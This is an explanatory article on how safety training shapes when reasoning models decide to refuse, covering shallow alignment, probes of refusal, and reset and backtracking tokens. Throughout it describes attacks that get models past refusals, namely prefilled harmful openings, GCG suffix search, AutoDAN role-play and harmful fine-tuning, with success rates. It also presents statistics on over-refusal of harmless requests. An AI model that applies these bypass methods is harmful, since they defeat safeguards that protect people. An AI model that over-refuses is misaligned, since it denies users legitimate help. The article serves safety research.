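# Training reasoning models to re-check safety at several points in their thinking

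## How safety training can stop at the first few words

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a burglary or a bomb. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Several groups have tried to make reasoning models safer by training them to re-check, once the trace has begun, whether the request or the reasoning so far is safe. The idea goes back to a finding that safety training in older chat models, which write no trace, had changed little beyond the first few words of an answer.

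### Where a refusal can come from

Take a user who asks for detailed instructions for breaking into someone's house. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | request) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × P(token 3 | request, tokens 1 and 2) × …

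This procedure never removes a token, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones, whoever wrote them. If someone else supplies the opening words of the answer (a prefill), the model continues from them just as it would from its own.

A chat model without a reasoning trace starts its answer right after the request, so its first tokens ("I cannot" or "Sure") already indicate whether it will refuse. A reasoning model writes a trace first, also token by token. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes three points at which such a model could settle on refusing. The outcome could be fixed before the trace starts. It could form within the trace, for example when the model has begun to compare window locks and then writes that the user never claimed to own the house. Or it could form when the model moves from the trace to the answer, in which case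 a trace full of burglary advice might still be followed by "I can't help with that". The paper's experiments on four open models showed that the trace does influence the outcome, though in one model this influence often came from the trace's opening sentence.

### Three ways to train a refusal

Safety training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its token probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer pairs the burglary request with a written refusal, and training makes each token of that refusal more probable given the tokens before it.

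Preference optimisation uses two answers to the same request, here the refusal and a set of burglary instructions, and makes the refusal more probable relative to the instructions. Its common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), measures how much each answer's probability has changed from that in a frozen copy of the starting model.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers of its own, a scoring system gives each a reward, and training makes the high-reward answers more likely and the rest less likely. For reasoning models, the reward commonly depends only on the final answer, as Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. A model that reasons through lock-picking tips before refusing then gets the same reward as one that recognises the burglary at once.

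### The comparison of aligned and unaligned models

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied which tokens safety training changes. They used two small models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, each in a base version, which had only been pretrained on general text, and an aligned version, which had also had safety training. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Then they ran both versions of each model on these answers and compared their predictions at every position.

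The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the aligned model's next-token probabilities differ from the base model's. If the aligned model gives token v the probability p(v) and the base model gives it q(v), the divergence is the sum of p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)) over the vocabulary, which is zero when the two models agree. In both model families, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would have.

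A second experiment gave the base models, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal. Without these words, the Llama base model produced harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions. When its answer had to start with "I cannot fulfill", the share fell to 5.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. A model trained on ordinary text has already learned how a sentence that opens with an apology tends to continue, so safety training can reduce harmful output just by making refusal openings more likely, without changing how the model behaves after them. The aligned Llama model did open with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

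Qi and colleagues use the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, and they showed that it is easy to bypass or undo. Prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer led the aligned Llama model to produce harmful output in 42.1% of cases, and prefilling forty raised this to 57.0%. Further training on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps, and the model's predictions for the early tokens changed the most.

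When the harmful training was repeated with the first five tokens held close to their original probabilities, the rate of harmful output reached only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the constraint. Refusal therefore depended mostly on the opening tokens.

Safety training can stop at the first few words even though the example refusals run to hundreds of tokens. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example refusals don't write ones that start with burglary tips and then break off. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with "I cannot" almost never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't penalized for what it would write after one.

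Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. If the base model already gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε after some position in a refusal, there is little left to correct, and each of those tokens produces an update at most on the order of √ε. Nearly all the learning therefore comes from the tokens before that position. Their theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but its assumption is idealised. In the Llama models they measured, the probability of the next token levelled off at around 0.5, which they interpret as a softer version of the same effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same problem, because early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive more of the learning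 signal.

The effects of safety training tend to concentrate in the first few words of a response, but training can counteract this. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the evidence for such shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings.

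### Examples that start badly and turn

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by training on text that people don't normally write. Each of their safety recovery examples combines a harmful request, a harmful answer cut off after k tokens, and a refusal. For the burglary request, the answer and refusal might read, "Step 1: Choose a time when I cannot fulfill your request." The refusal starts mid-sentence, with no transition. Training raises the probability of the refusal given the harmful opening, but excludes the opening from the loss so that the model does not learn to write it.

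They trained the already aligned Llama model on 256 such triplets. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The rest of the training data paired harmless requests with the model's own earlier answers. This data carried 80% of the weight, to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

With forty harmful tokens prefilled, harmful output fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request, it fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark. The model remained vulnerable to deliberate retraining on harmful data. The recipe also worked on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reused it there with the same settings, and harmful output after a ten-token prefill fell from 81.5% to 0.6%.

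Training a model to recover from harmful openings protects it less well when harmful text appears later in the answer. Lyu and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model on recovery examples with 50-token harmful openings, then attacked it by inserting a harmful span at a random point inside a refusal. With a 50-token span, the attack succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 9.0% when the span was at the start of the answer. Training on insertions at random points reduced the 22.3% to 3.4%. The weaker protection later in the answer is a problem for reasoning models, because a long trace can turn unsafe at any point. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, said in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep alignment is necessary but not sufficient for robust defences.

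Earlier safety training had mostly tried to prevent a bad opening, whereas the recovery examples start with one and teach the model to recover from it. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a special token to mark the point where the model turns back. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, group this method with the recovery examples as forms of resetting. Peng and colleagues put the bad opening in the reasoning trace instead of the answer and used reinforcement learning to reward recovery from it.

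Qi's examples contain no judgement between the harmful words and the refusal. Re-check training tries to add one, and the model may already have information to base it on. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the longer a harmful answer runs, the easier it is to detect from the model's internal state, if that state is read at an inserted copy of the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The signal is much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer.

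### Two error rates

A safety method can fail by letting a model answer harmful prompts. The share it answers is the harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. A method can also fail through over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful request, such as a question from someone locked out of their own house.

The rate at which a model answers harmful requests and the rate at which it refuses harmless ones mean little separately. Suppose a model faces 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that look similar. It answers 30 of the harmful ones and refuses 4 of the harmless ones. Training A makes it refuse, at random, two thirds of all the requests it used to answer, both harmful and harmless. Training B teaches it to distinguish more of the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

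| Invented example | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 4% |
| After training A | 10% | 68% |
| After training B | 10% | 4% |

A paper that printed only the first column would credit both trainings with the same gain, although A taught the model nothing about harm.

Real models vary widely in both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B had 0.30% harmful compliance and 11.12% over-refusal, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B had 29.71% and 0.26%. Airavata-7B had high rates of both, at 11.70% and 40.70%, but Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both, so a low rate of one does not require a high rate of the other. The tradeoff can still appear within a single line of models.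 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more.

Over-refusal often depends on how a request is worded. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition. Models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them. Re-checking safety could reduce over-refusal if the model weighs the purpose of the request, but would increase it if the model reacts to alarming words.

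Qi's recovery training left scores on six general benchmarks roughly unchanged. Those benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, coding and the like. None consists of harmless requests that look harmful, so the scores are weak evidence about over-refusal.

### Later thinking or later wording

The part of the text that caused a refusal can't be determined from either error rate. Two reasoning models trained to re-check could have identical error rates and both refuse the burglary request, each with a sentence in its trace noting that the instructions could help a burglar. The first model would have given the instructions without that sentence. The second had already committed to refusing in its opening line, and its trace includes the sentence because the training examples had one like it.

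An argument by Lyu and colleagues gives some reason to expect the second case. If a training trace opens with suspicion, the safety reasoning that follows is easy to predict, so the model would learn mostly from the opening. Their argument was about answers, so whether it also applies to traces needs testing.

Token-by-token comparison cannot by itself show whether safety training reaches past the first few words. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) found that, on safety prompts, a safety-trained reasoning model's divergence from its base model stayed high through both the trace and the answer, and presents this as evidence of deep alignment. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment before a decision token, and the divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. But Qi and colleagues themselves noted, in the 2025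 conference version of their paper, that KL divergence measures only how much two models differ, not whether the difference is towards safety or away from it. A model that decided in its first sentence and then wrote three paragraphs of policy language would also differ from its base model at every token.

The question is therefore whether re-check training causes later thinking to affect the model's decision, or leaves an early decision in place and adds more safety language after it. If it only adds language, an attacker who gets a model past its opening sentence would meet little more resistance than Qi's prefills did in 2024.

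## Where current reasoning models settle on refusing

To measure how much a current model's later thinking affects whether it refuses, some researchers stop a reasoning trace partway, have the model write the rest many times, and count how often it refuses. Others try to predict the answer from the model's internal state as it thinks. The two methods can give opposite impressions of the same model.

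### Answers that follow the same trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues assembled 1,946 requests from five public test sets, some plainly harmful and some borderline. One of their four models was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had learned to reason about written safety policies. It refused most of the requests, so they added 500 more borderline ones for their first experiment. The other three were distilled models, which learn by imitating the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Two of these, built on Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, learned from DeepSeek-R1, and the third, Qwen3-8B, learned from a larger Qwen3 model.

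For every request, each model wrote five separate traces and, after each trace, five separate answers. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer), using the request and the answer but not the trace.

The comparison uses the standard deviation, a measure of spread that is 0 when all scores are equal and 0.5 when half are 0 and half are 1. For example, a model might write two traces about the burglary request, with every answer scoring 0 after one trace and 1 after the other. The spread is then 0.5 across all the answers but 0 after either trace, so the outcome depended entirely on which trace the model wrote. Both figures would be 0 if the request alone had settled the outcome, and near 0.5 if the model had settled it only when it started the answer.

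| Model | Average score | Spread across all answers to a request | Spread after a single trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Qwen-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

In all four models, answers that followed the same trace varied less than answers to the same request overall. Part of this difference arises because five answers usually show less spread than 25, even when they come from the same source. If a model complied with a request one time in ten at random, regardless of its trace, the average spread would still drop from about 0.27 across 25 answers to about 0.17 within groups of five. The averages for the three distilled models are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

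The drop in GPT-OSS-20B, to a fifteenth of the original spread, is much too large for that explanation. The explanation also can't account for certain single requests where the trace determined the outcome. When asked to teach identity theft, the distilled Llama model wrote five traces, each followed by ten answers. All ten answers scored 0 for three of the traces and 1 for the other two.

The distilled models' scores kept a spread of roughly 0.1 even after a fixed trace. Because the score is graded, some of that spread reflects how detailed the harmful answers were, but some may come from traces that left the outcome undecided until the answer began. A low spread across all answers does not prove that a model settled the outcome early, because, as Yamaguchi and colleagues note, it could reason its way to the same refusal every time.

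### Regenerating a trace from each sentence

To find where in a trace the outcome settles, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut traces into sentences. They had the model write a trace and an answer ten times from the request alone, then continue ten times from the first sentence of an existing trace, then from the first two sentences, and so on to the end. Once all ten continuations end the same way, the remaining sentences make little difference. Ten is a small sample, since ten compliant continuations in a row are still compatible with a true refusal rate of about a quarter. The average over many traces is therefore more reliable than the settling point of any one trace.

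The experiment used only two models, the distilled Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, with 32 requests for each. The requests were chosen because the trace clearly drove the outcome, with a spread of at least 0.43 across all answers and at most 0.03 after a single trace. Such requests are unusual, especially for GPT-OSS-20B, whose average spread was 0.045. The experiment therefore shows where the outcome settles when the trace matters, but not how often it does.

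On its selected requests, the distilled Llama model tended to settle early. The variation between continuations dropped sharply near the start of the trace, often after one sentence, and stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation shrank gradually over the trace.

The opening sentences that had such an effect in the Llama model often meant nearly the same thing. Yamaguchi and colleagues took several openings that the model had written for the same request and had it continue each one 15 times. For the identity-theft request, an opening that noted someone was asking for this led to a refusal every time. An opening that took up the same task in the first person, as something to work out, led to almost full compliance, with an average score of 0.98. In the results they print for six requests, openings that mentioned the user or someone asking averaged at most 0.11, while most of the others scored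 between 0.18 and 0.99.

These openings differ mainly in whether the trace treats the request as another person's question or as the model's own task, and few of them include a judgement about harm. The Llama model wrote these sentences, but they had broadly similar effects in the distilled Qwen-7B model. Both models may have learned the association from their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test.

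In a model of this kind, training could lower harmful compliance just by making reasoning traces open with a remark about the user, which would repeat in the trace what Qi and colleagues found in answers.

Policy training may explain the gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation could explain the abrupt pattern in the other model, since a student model that copies traces may learn the form of deliberation without its function. Comparing two models isn't enough to confirm either explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the models also differ in size. In addition, the models have different developers and architectures, and only GPT-OSS-20B went through reinforcement learning.

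The requests also differed, because each model's 32 came from its own high-spread set. The printed examples for the Llama model include the identity-theft request and a request for a fake news story meant to cause panic. The examples for GPT-OSS-20B include a request for a social-media post against surrogacy, which a safety policy might reasonably allow or forbid. GPT-OSS-20B may have settled gradually partly because its cases were harder. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) did not select requests by their spread, and found that the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the trace in four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B.

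### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked at the internal state of reasoning models and found what appeared to be a very late change of course. At each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads some property from them. Yin and colleagues trained one to predict refusal, and call its output the refusal score:

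refusal score at token j = σ(w · h_j + b)

Here h_j is the list of activations at token j in the model's last layer, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Yin and colleagues trained the probe on harmful requests the model had refused and harmless ones it had answered. For each example, they fed in the request, the trace and the fixed marker that closes the trace, and took the activations at the last token. With 256 examples, the probe reached more than 95% accuracy on held-out cases. They then applied it to every token from the start of the request to the end of the thinking.

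In models that did badly on safety tests, the refusal score climbed to a plateau, then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, which form the closing marker. Yin and colleagues call this fall the refusal cliff. The plateau was about as high as in better-aligned models of the same family. In models that did well on the tests, such as Microsoft's Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, the score fell little or not at all, and sometimes rose. Yin and colleagues interpret this to mean that the poorly aligned models recognise the harm and intend to refuse for most of the trace, until something suppresses the intention just before the answer.

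To find what lowers the score at the closing marker, researchers examined the attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The marker is the same in every trace, so the cause must come from the earlier text. They fed each head's contribution into the probe separately and found that a small number of heads pushed strongly towards compliance. Switching off 3% of the heads brought harmful compliance below 10%.

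That experiment is stronger evidence than the scores because it changed the models' answers. It does not show that the last tokens alone were responsible, because the operation, as Yin and colleagues define it, scales down a head's output at every token. They also report no over-refusal rate, so the models may have become more likely to refuse any request.

In a further test, the later thinking did affect refusal. When Yin and colleagues cut traces short and forced an immediate answer, the cliff was smaller and the models refused more often, so the removed part of the trace had been making refusal less likely. By contrast, *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that the written trace helps sustain refusal on requests that the distilled Llama-8B normally refuses.

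Yin and colleagues also used the cliff to choose training data. From about 40,000 safety examples, they selected the 700 with the largest fall from plateau to final score and fine-tuned two distilled models on only those. On two test sets, harmful compliance fell from 19–38% to 3–6%. Training on the full set lowered it further, to 1–2.5%, but reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test slightly more. Their abstract puts the selected share at 1.7% of the data, which roughly matches 700 out of 40,000, but their introduction puts it at 1.3%.

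The repair suggests that these models needed little new training to refuse. It is weaker evidence for the cliff, because the reported comparisons do not include 700 randomly chosen examples. Qi and colleagues had changed a chat model's behaviour with only 256 recovery examples, so a small random set might also have worked well.

### What a probe trained on the last token can show

The plateau is the least certain part of this account. The probe was trained only on activations at the last token, so its scores in the middle of a trace come from states unlike any in its training data. This is a reason to doubt that a high score there means the same thing as a high score at the end. Position alone cannot explain the cliff, though, because the better-aligned models went through the same procedure and showed little or no cliff.

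The fall in the average score at the cliff adds to the doubt, because the average would stay the same if the scores were accurate. If a score of 0.9 in the middle of a trace meant a 90% chance of refusal, nine in ten traces with that score would end in refusal. Those traces would have a final score of 1 and the rest would have 0, so the average would still be 0.9. Since the average falls, either the scores in the middle overstate the chance of refusal or the scores at the end understate it.

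The probe may instead be detecting whether a request is harmful. In its training examples, the model refused only harmful requests and answered only harmless ones, so a classifier could separate the two groups by detecting harm just as well as by detecting a coming refusal. A high plateau may therefore mean only that the model still represents the request as harmful.

A better test would use harmful requests with both outcomes, refusal and compliance, and make the comparison separately at each position. Ri and colleagues came close to this by measuring how far apart the activations of refusing and complying traces were at each point. The activations were well separated at the start and end of thinking, but much less so in between. That is hard to reconcile with a firm intention to refuse that lasts through the middle of the trace, though they mostly studied different models.

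If the plateau reflects the harmfulness of the request, the two groups' accounts of the distilled Llama-8B no longer conflict. An opening sentence could commit the model to complying while its activations still represented the request as harmful until the last few tokens.

### Noticing harm and deciding to refuse

A small medical study supports the distinction between noticing harm and deciding to refuse. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, tested Google's Gemma-3-27B on 20 harmful clinical requests, such as fabricating trial data, and 20 ordinary clinical questions. Gemma refused 14 of the harmful requests and complied with the other six. It is an ordinary chat model and wrote no reasoning trace. The "thoughts" in the study are its activations, which a second model was trained to turn into short plain-language descriptions. A third model labelled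 each description as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal.

| What the descriptions contained | 14 harmful requests refused | 6 harmful requests answered | 20 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concern while Gemma read the request | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Refusal while Gemma read the request | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal while Gemma wrote its answer | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Safety concern while Gemma read a request distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but it did not predict whether Gemma would refuse. It was present for all six harmful requests that Gemma went on to answer. Refusal mostly became readable only after Gemma started writing.

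Hauke and colleagues conclude that the commitment to refuse seems to form during writing. Their evidence for this is less direct than their evidence that concern and refusal can occur separately. Gemma always produced its most likely next token, so strictly speaking the request determined the outcome before writing began. The study shows when its method could detect a refusal, but may miss an earlier decision. The descriptions may also reflect the describing model's training as well as Gemma's activations. The study also included only six answered requests, a very small sample.

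The same distinction has some support in a reasoning model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that GPT-OSS-20B encodes harmfulness and refusal almost separately. In a test of only 17 requests, the content of the model's reasoning trace could move its decision toward either refusing or complying.

For re-check training, this means a model may detect harm and still comply, and a safety remark in its trace may only verbalize information already present in its activations.

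### Three measures of depth

Three terms help distinguish what these experiments measure. Early readability is how well someone can predict the final outcome from the model's internal state before it writes any visible thinking. The commitment point is the place in the trace after which regenerating the rest almost always leads to the same outcome. Recoverability is how often the model reaches a safe answer after its trace has turned unsafe.

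The figures below are invented. They cover three traces that one model might write for the burglary request, all of which end with instructions for the burglar. Each figure is the share of refusals when the model regenerates everything after a given point in the trace.

| Regenerating from | Trace A: settles early | Trace B: settles gradually | Trace C: drops late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
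| The first sentence | 3% | 46% | 70% |
| A quarter of the trace | 2% | 38% | 85% |
| Half of the trace | 2% | 25% | 90% |
| Three quarters of the trace | 1% | 12% | 90% |
| The whole trace | 0% | 2% | 4% |

If "almost always" means at least 95% of the time, trace A reaches its commitment point after one sentence, as many traces from the distilled Llama model do. Traces B and C reach theirs only in the last quarter. B resembles the average pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, where each part of the trace changes the odds a little.

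Trace C must be rare. The 90% refusal rate at the three-quarter mark is an average over all the ways the trace could end, so at most about one ending in ten can take it down to 4%. If a model's refusal score collapses at the end of nearly every harmful trace, and the model regenerates a trace from the halfway point, the score would collapse again and the model would usually comply. Its refusal rates would look like trace A's in the table, even though the probe showed a cliff. An early commitment point therefore means that the outcome has become predictable, but the step that produces it may still come later.

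The table does not show how well a probe could predict the outcome early in a trace. No probe could distinguish these three traces before they begin, because they share a request, so the model's internal state is the same until the first word of thinking. That starting state is also the same for the half of all traces that end in refusal. A probe can predict outcomes early only across different requests, since the model nearly always refuses some and nearly always answers others. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, found that a probe on activations from early in a trace already predicts fairly well whether the final answer will be safe. Ri and colleagues obtained good predictions from the first token of thinking. Both results are compatible with the outcome depending on the trace for a minority of requests, such as those Yamaguchi and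 colleagues selected. Accurate early prediction may also be harmless, since many requests are easy to judge at once.

If each trace in the table already contained usable burglary instructions by its halfway point, its recoverability there would be the chance that the model still refuses, which is 2% for trace A, 25% for trace B and 90% for trace C. Recoverability can also depend on who wrote the unsafe text. A model may recover more or less easily from a prefill in an unfamiliar style than from its own reasoning, so results from one case may not carry over to the other.

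A model can settle on refusal early and still recover poorly from an unsafe opening, as the aligned Llama chat model did in Qi and colleagues' prefill tests. Training that only changed how traces open could raise the refusal rate from the request alone without changing the rate from halfway through the trace. For later thinking to matter, training would have to raise the halfway rate on traces that have turned unsafe, but not on harmless requests.

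## Special tokens that make a model stop and reassess

A token that means "start over" can make a model judge safety again partway through a text. Zhang and colleagues introduced such a token in September 2024. They reasoned that training cannot prevent every unsafe answer, and that a model may recognise harm more easily after it has written a few words. Their models wrote answers without a reasoning trace, so their results concern re-checking within answers. Later methods placed similar tokens inside the trace, or between the trace and the answer.

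### The reset token

When a model writes the reset token, the software that runs it shows the user only what follows. For the burglary request, the model might write "Step 1: Choose a time when", then the reset token, then a refusal, and the user would see only the refusal. The hidden text remains in the model's context, where it can inform the second attempt, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can read it. With Qi's recovery examples, by contrast, the harmful words stay in the answer.

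Zhang and colleagues first taught the token by supervised fine-tuning. Each example has a request x, a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻. They cut the unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled the part before the cut as unsafe. A late cut would waste tokens, and a very early one would leave no sign of harm to react to. Training then minimises

loss = −log P(reset, y⁺ | x, opening of y⁻) − log P(y⁺ | x)

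The first term raises the probability of the reset and the safe answer after the unsafe opening. The loss excludes the opening, as in Qi's recovery examples. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers.

Next came DPO, with one kind of pair that favours resetting and one that discourages it.

| Purpose of the pair | Preferred text | Rejected text |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage a reset | Unsafe opening, reset, safe answer | The whole unsafe answer |
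| Discourage a reset | The whole safe answer | Safe opening, reset, unsafe answer |

The two texts in a pair share an opening, which cancels out because DPO depends only on the difference between the texts. The model therefore learns whether to reset or continue after that opening.

In the pair meant to discourage resets, the rejected text both resets and ends in an unsafe answer. A model can therefore satisfy the pair by writing safe text after a reset, without resetting less often. Zhang and colleagues mention an alternative in which the rejected text resets from one safe answer to another, but they did not try it.

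### Fewer violations and many resets

Zhang and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on about nine general examples for every safety example. They trained the baselines on the same data without resets. All models then answered 1,033 harmful prompts, always choosing the most probable token, and Llama Guard 2 judged the answers.

| Training | Llama: unsafe answers | Llama: resets | Gemma: unsafe answers | Gemma: resets |
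|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no reset token | 5.3% | – | 10.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning with resets | 4.8% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO, no reset token | 5.2% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Fine-tuning and DPO with resets | 1.5% | 49.9% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

The same classifier chose the training cuts and judged the results, so the models may have learned its particular notion of harm.

After fine-tuning alone, Llama reset only 0.2% of its own answers, although 4.8% were unsafe. When an attacker prefilled the start of a compliant answer, the same model reset 66.7% of the time. It had learned to react to openings that someone else supplied, as in its training examples, and it didn't often reset its own text until after DPO.

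By then the model was resetting far more often than it needed to. Llama reset on half the prompts, while the baseline had answered only 5.2% of them unsafely, so at least nine in ten resets were on prompts the baseline had answered safely. In one printed example, the model refuses, explains that the request is criminal, resets, and refuses again.

On these harmful prompts, resetting delayed the first useful word by about a second on average and cut useful output per second by about 12%. An operator can reduce the delay by lowering the reset token's score before the model samples each token. Lowering it slightly removed most of the slowdown and left safety about the same. Lowering it by 20 points, which divides the odds of a reset by almost 500 million, doubled the share of unsafe answers. That would still be about 3%, less than the baseline's 5.2%, so some of the safety improvement probably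 came from the preference training itself and not from resets.

The models almost never reset on ordinary prompts, and their scores on a general helpfulness test changed little. Zhang and colleagues did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where false alarms are most likely.

### Where in the answer the resets come

The main printed example is a request for a manifesto urging union workers to violence. The baseline model writes the manifesto, while the resetting model writes "Sure," then resets and asks the user to explain the request in a non-violent way. After one word, the only evidence of harm is the request itself, which the model had already read, so this reset is still an early decision, made one word later than an ordinary refusal.

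The 2024 paper gives the share of answers that contain a reset but not where the resets occur, which can only be estimated roughly from the lost output. If resets waste 12% of all tokens and occur in half the answers, the discarded text makes up about a quarter of those answers, assuming they are about as long as the rest. The average reset would then come well after the first word, though a few very late resets could raise that average a lot. Two other printed examples have resets after two or three sentences. In one, the model discards a polite deflection of a request for a fake-news tutorial, and in the other it discards an outright refusal, so neither clearly shows the model noticing harm late.

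Random sampling gives better evidence of recovery, because a model that draws its tokens at random produces a bad opening more often. Sampling raised the Llama baseline's rate of unsafe answers from 5.2% to 14.4%, but the resetting model's only from 1.5% to 2.8%. Even when Zhang and colleagues let the baseline answer twice and kept the safer answer, it was less safe than a single sample from the resetting model, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain.

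The resetting model resisted prefilling much better than AutoDAN, an attack that wraps the request in a long role-play prompt. Prefilling succeeded against 85.0% of prompts on the Llama baseline and 2.6% on the resetting model, which reset 98.9% of the time. AutoDAN still succeeded 37.0% of the time, even though the model reset in 84.5% of its answers. Those two figures add up to 121.5%, so in at least 21.5% of cases the model reset and still gave a harmful answer. A reset removes only the model's own words, so the attacker's prompt stays in the context.

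The researchers also built an attack against the reset token, using a version of the string search GCG that also tries to keep the probability of a reset below about 0.7% at every token. It succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 16.5% for ordinary GCG. This attack has to suppress the reset token throughout the answer, whereas an attack on an ordinary refusal mostly has to prevent the model from refusing at the start.

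### Undoing only part of a text

*BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models to correct only the offending passage instead of discarding the whole answer. Discarding everything makes sense when the whole answer is harmful, but not when a model has written pages of correct code and one offensive comment. The model writes a backtrack token, copies out the passage it wants to remove, writes a replace token, and continues with a safe version. Each safety policy has its own pair of tokens, so an operator can relax one policy, for instance for a medical researcher, and keep the others.

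The BSAFE test used 100 answers that began helpfully and then started a toxic passage. Gemma-2-9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases after ordinary instruction training and in 9% after BSAFE training. A "reset" model still did so in 45%, but it used the method of Qi and colleagues, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of Zhang's reset token.

Sel and colleagues replaced the copying step in their 2026 successor, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*. The model now names the type of violation and then writes a token that means "go back by X tokens". As with the reset token, the serving software deletes the text, but it stays in the model's context. They also changed the training data, because a judge had preferred an ordinary model's answers to those of a BSAFE-trained one 71.8% of the time. The new data starts from a good answer by the model being trained and inserts a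 violation at a random but plausible point, so the right number of tokens to delete and the right continuation are known exactly.

After fine-tuning on this data, the model practises on its own answers, and a second language model acts as critic. The rewards are:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Backtracked from a real violation and continued well | +1 |
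| Backtracked from a real violation and continued badly | −0.2 |
| Backtracked when nothing was wrong | −0.5 |
| Left a violation in place | −1 |

Unlike the 2024 preference pairs, these rewards directly penalise a needless correction. They also imply a probability threshold for backtracking. Suppose every correction succeeds, and let p be the probability that the text so far contains a violation. The average reward is p − 0.5(1 − p) for backtracking and (1 − p) − p for carrying on, so backtracking has the higher average reward when p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

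Across five Gemma and Llama models, fine-tuning alone cut harmful compliance from 68–81% to 3–6% when an attacker inserted harmful text in the middle of an answer. Reinforcement learning brought no further improvement (3–7%). On ordinary harmful requests, where the model writes all the text itself, fine-tuning left harmful compliance at 14–17% and reinforcement learning cut it to 1–2%. Zhang's Llama model had shown a similar pattern. Training on inserted violations teaches a model to correct them, but it seems to need further training to correct its own mistakes.

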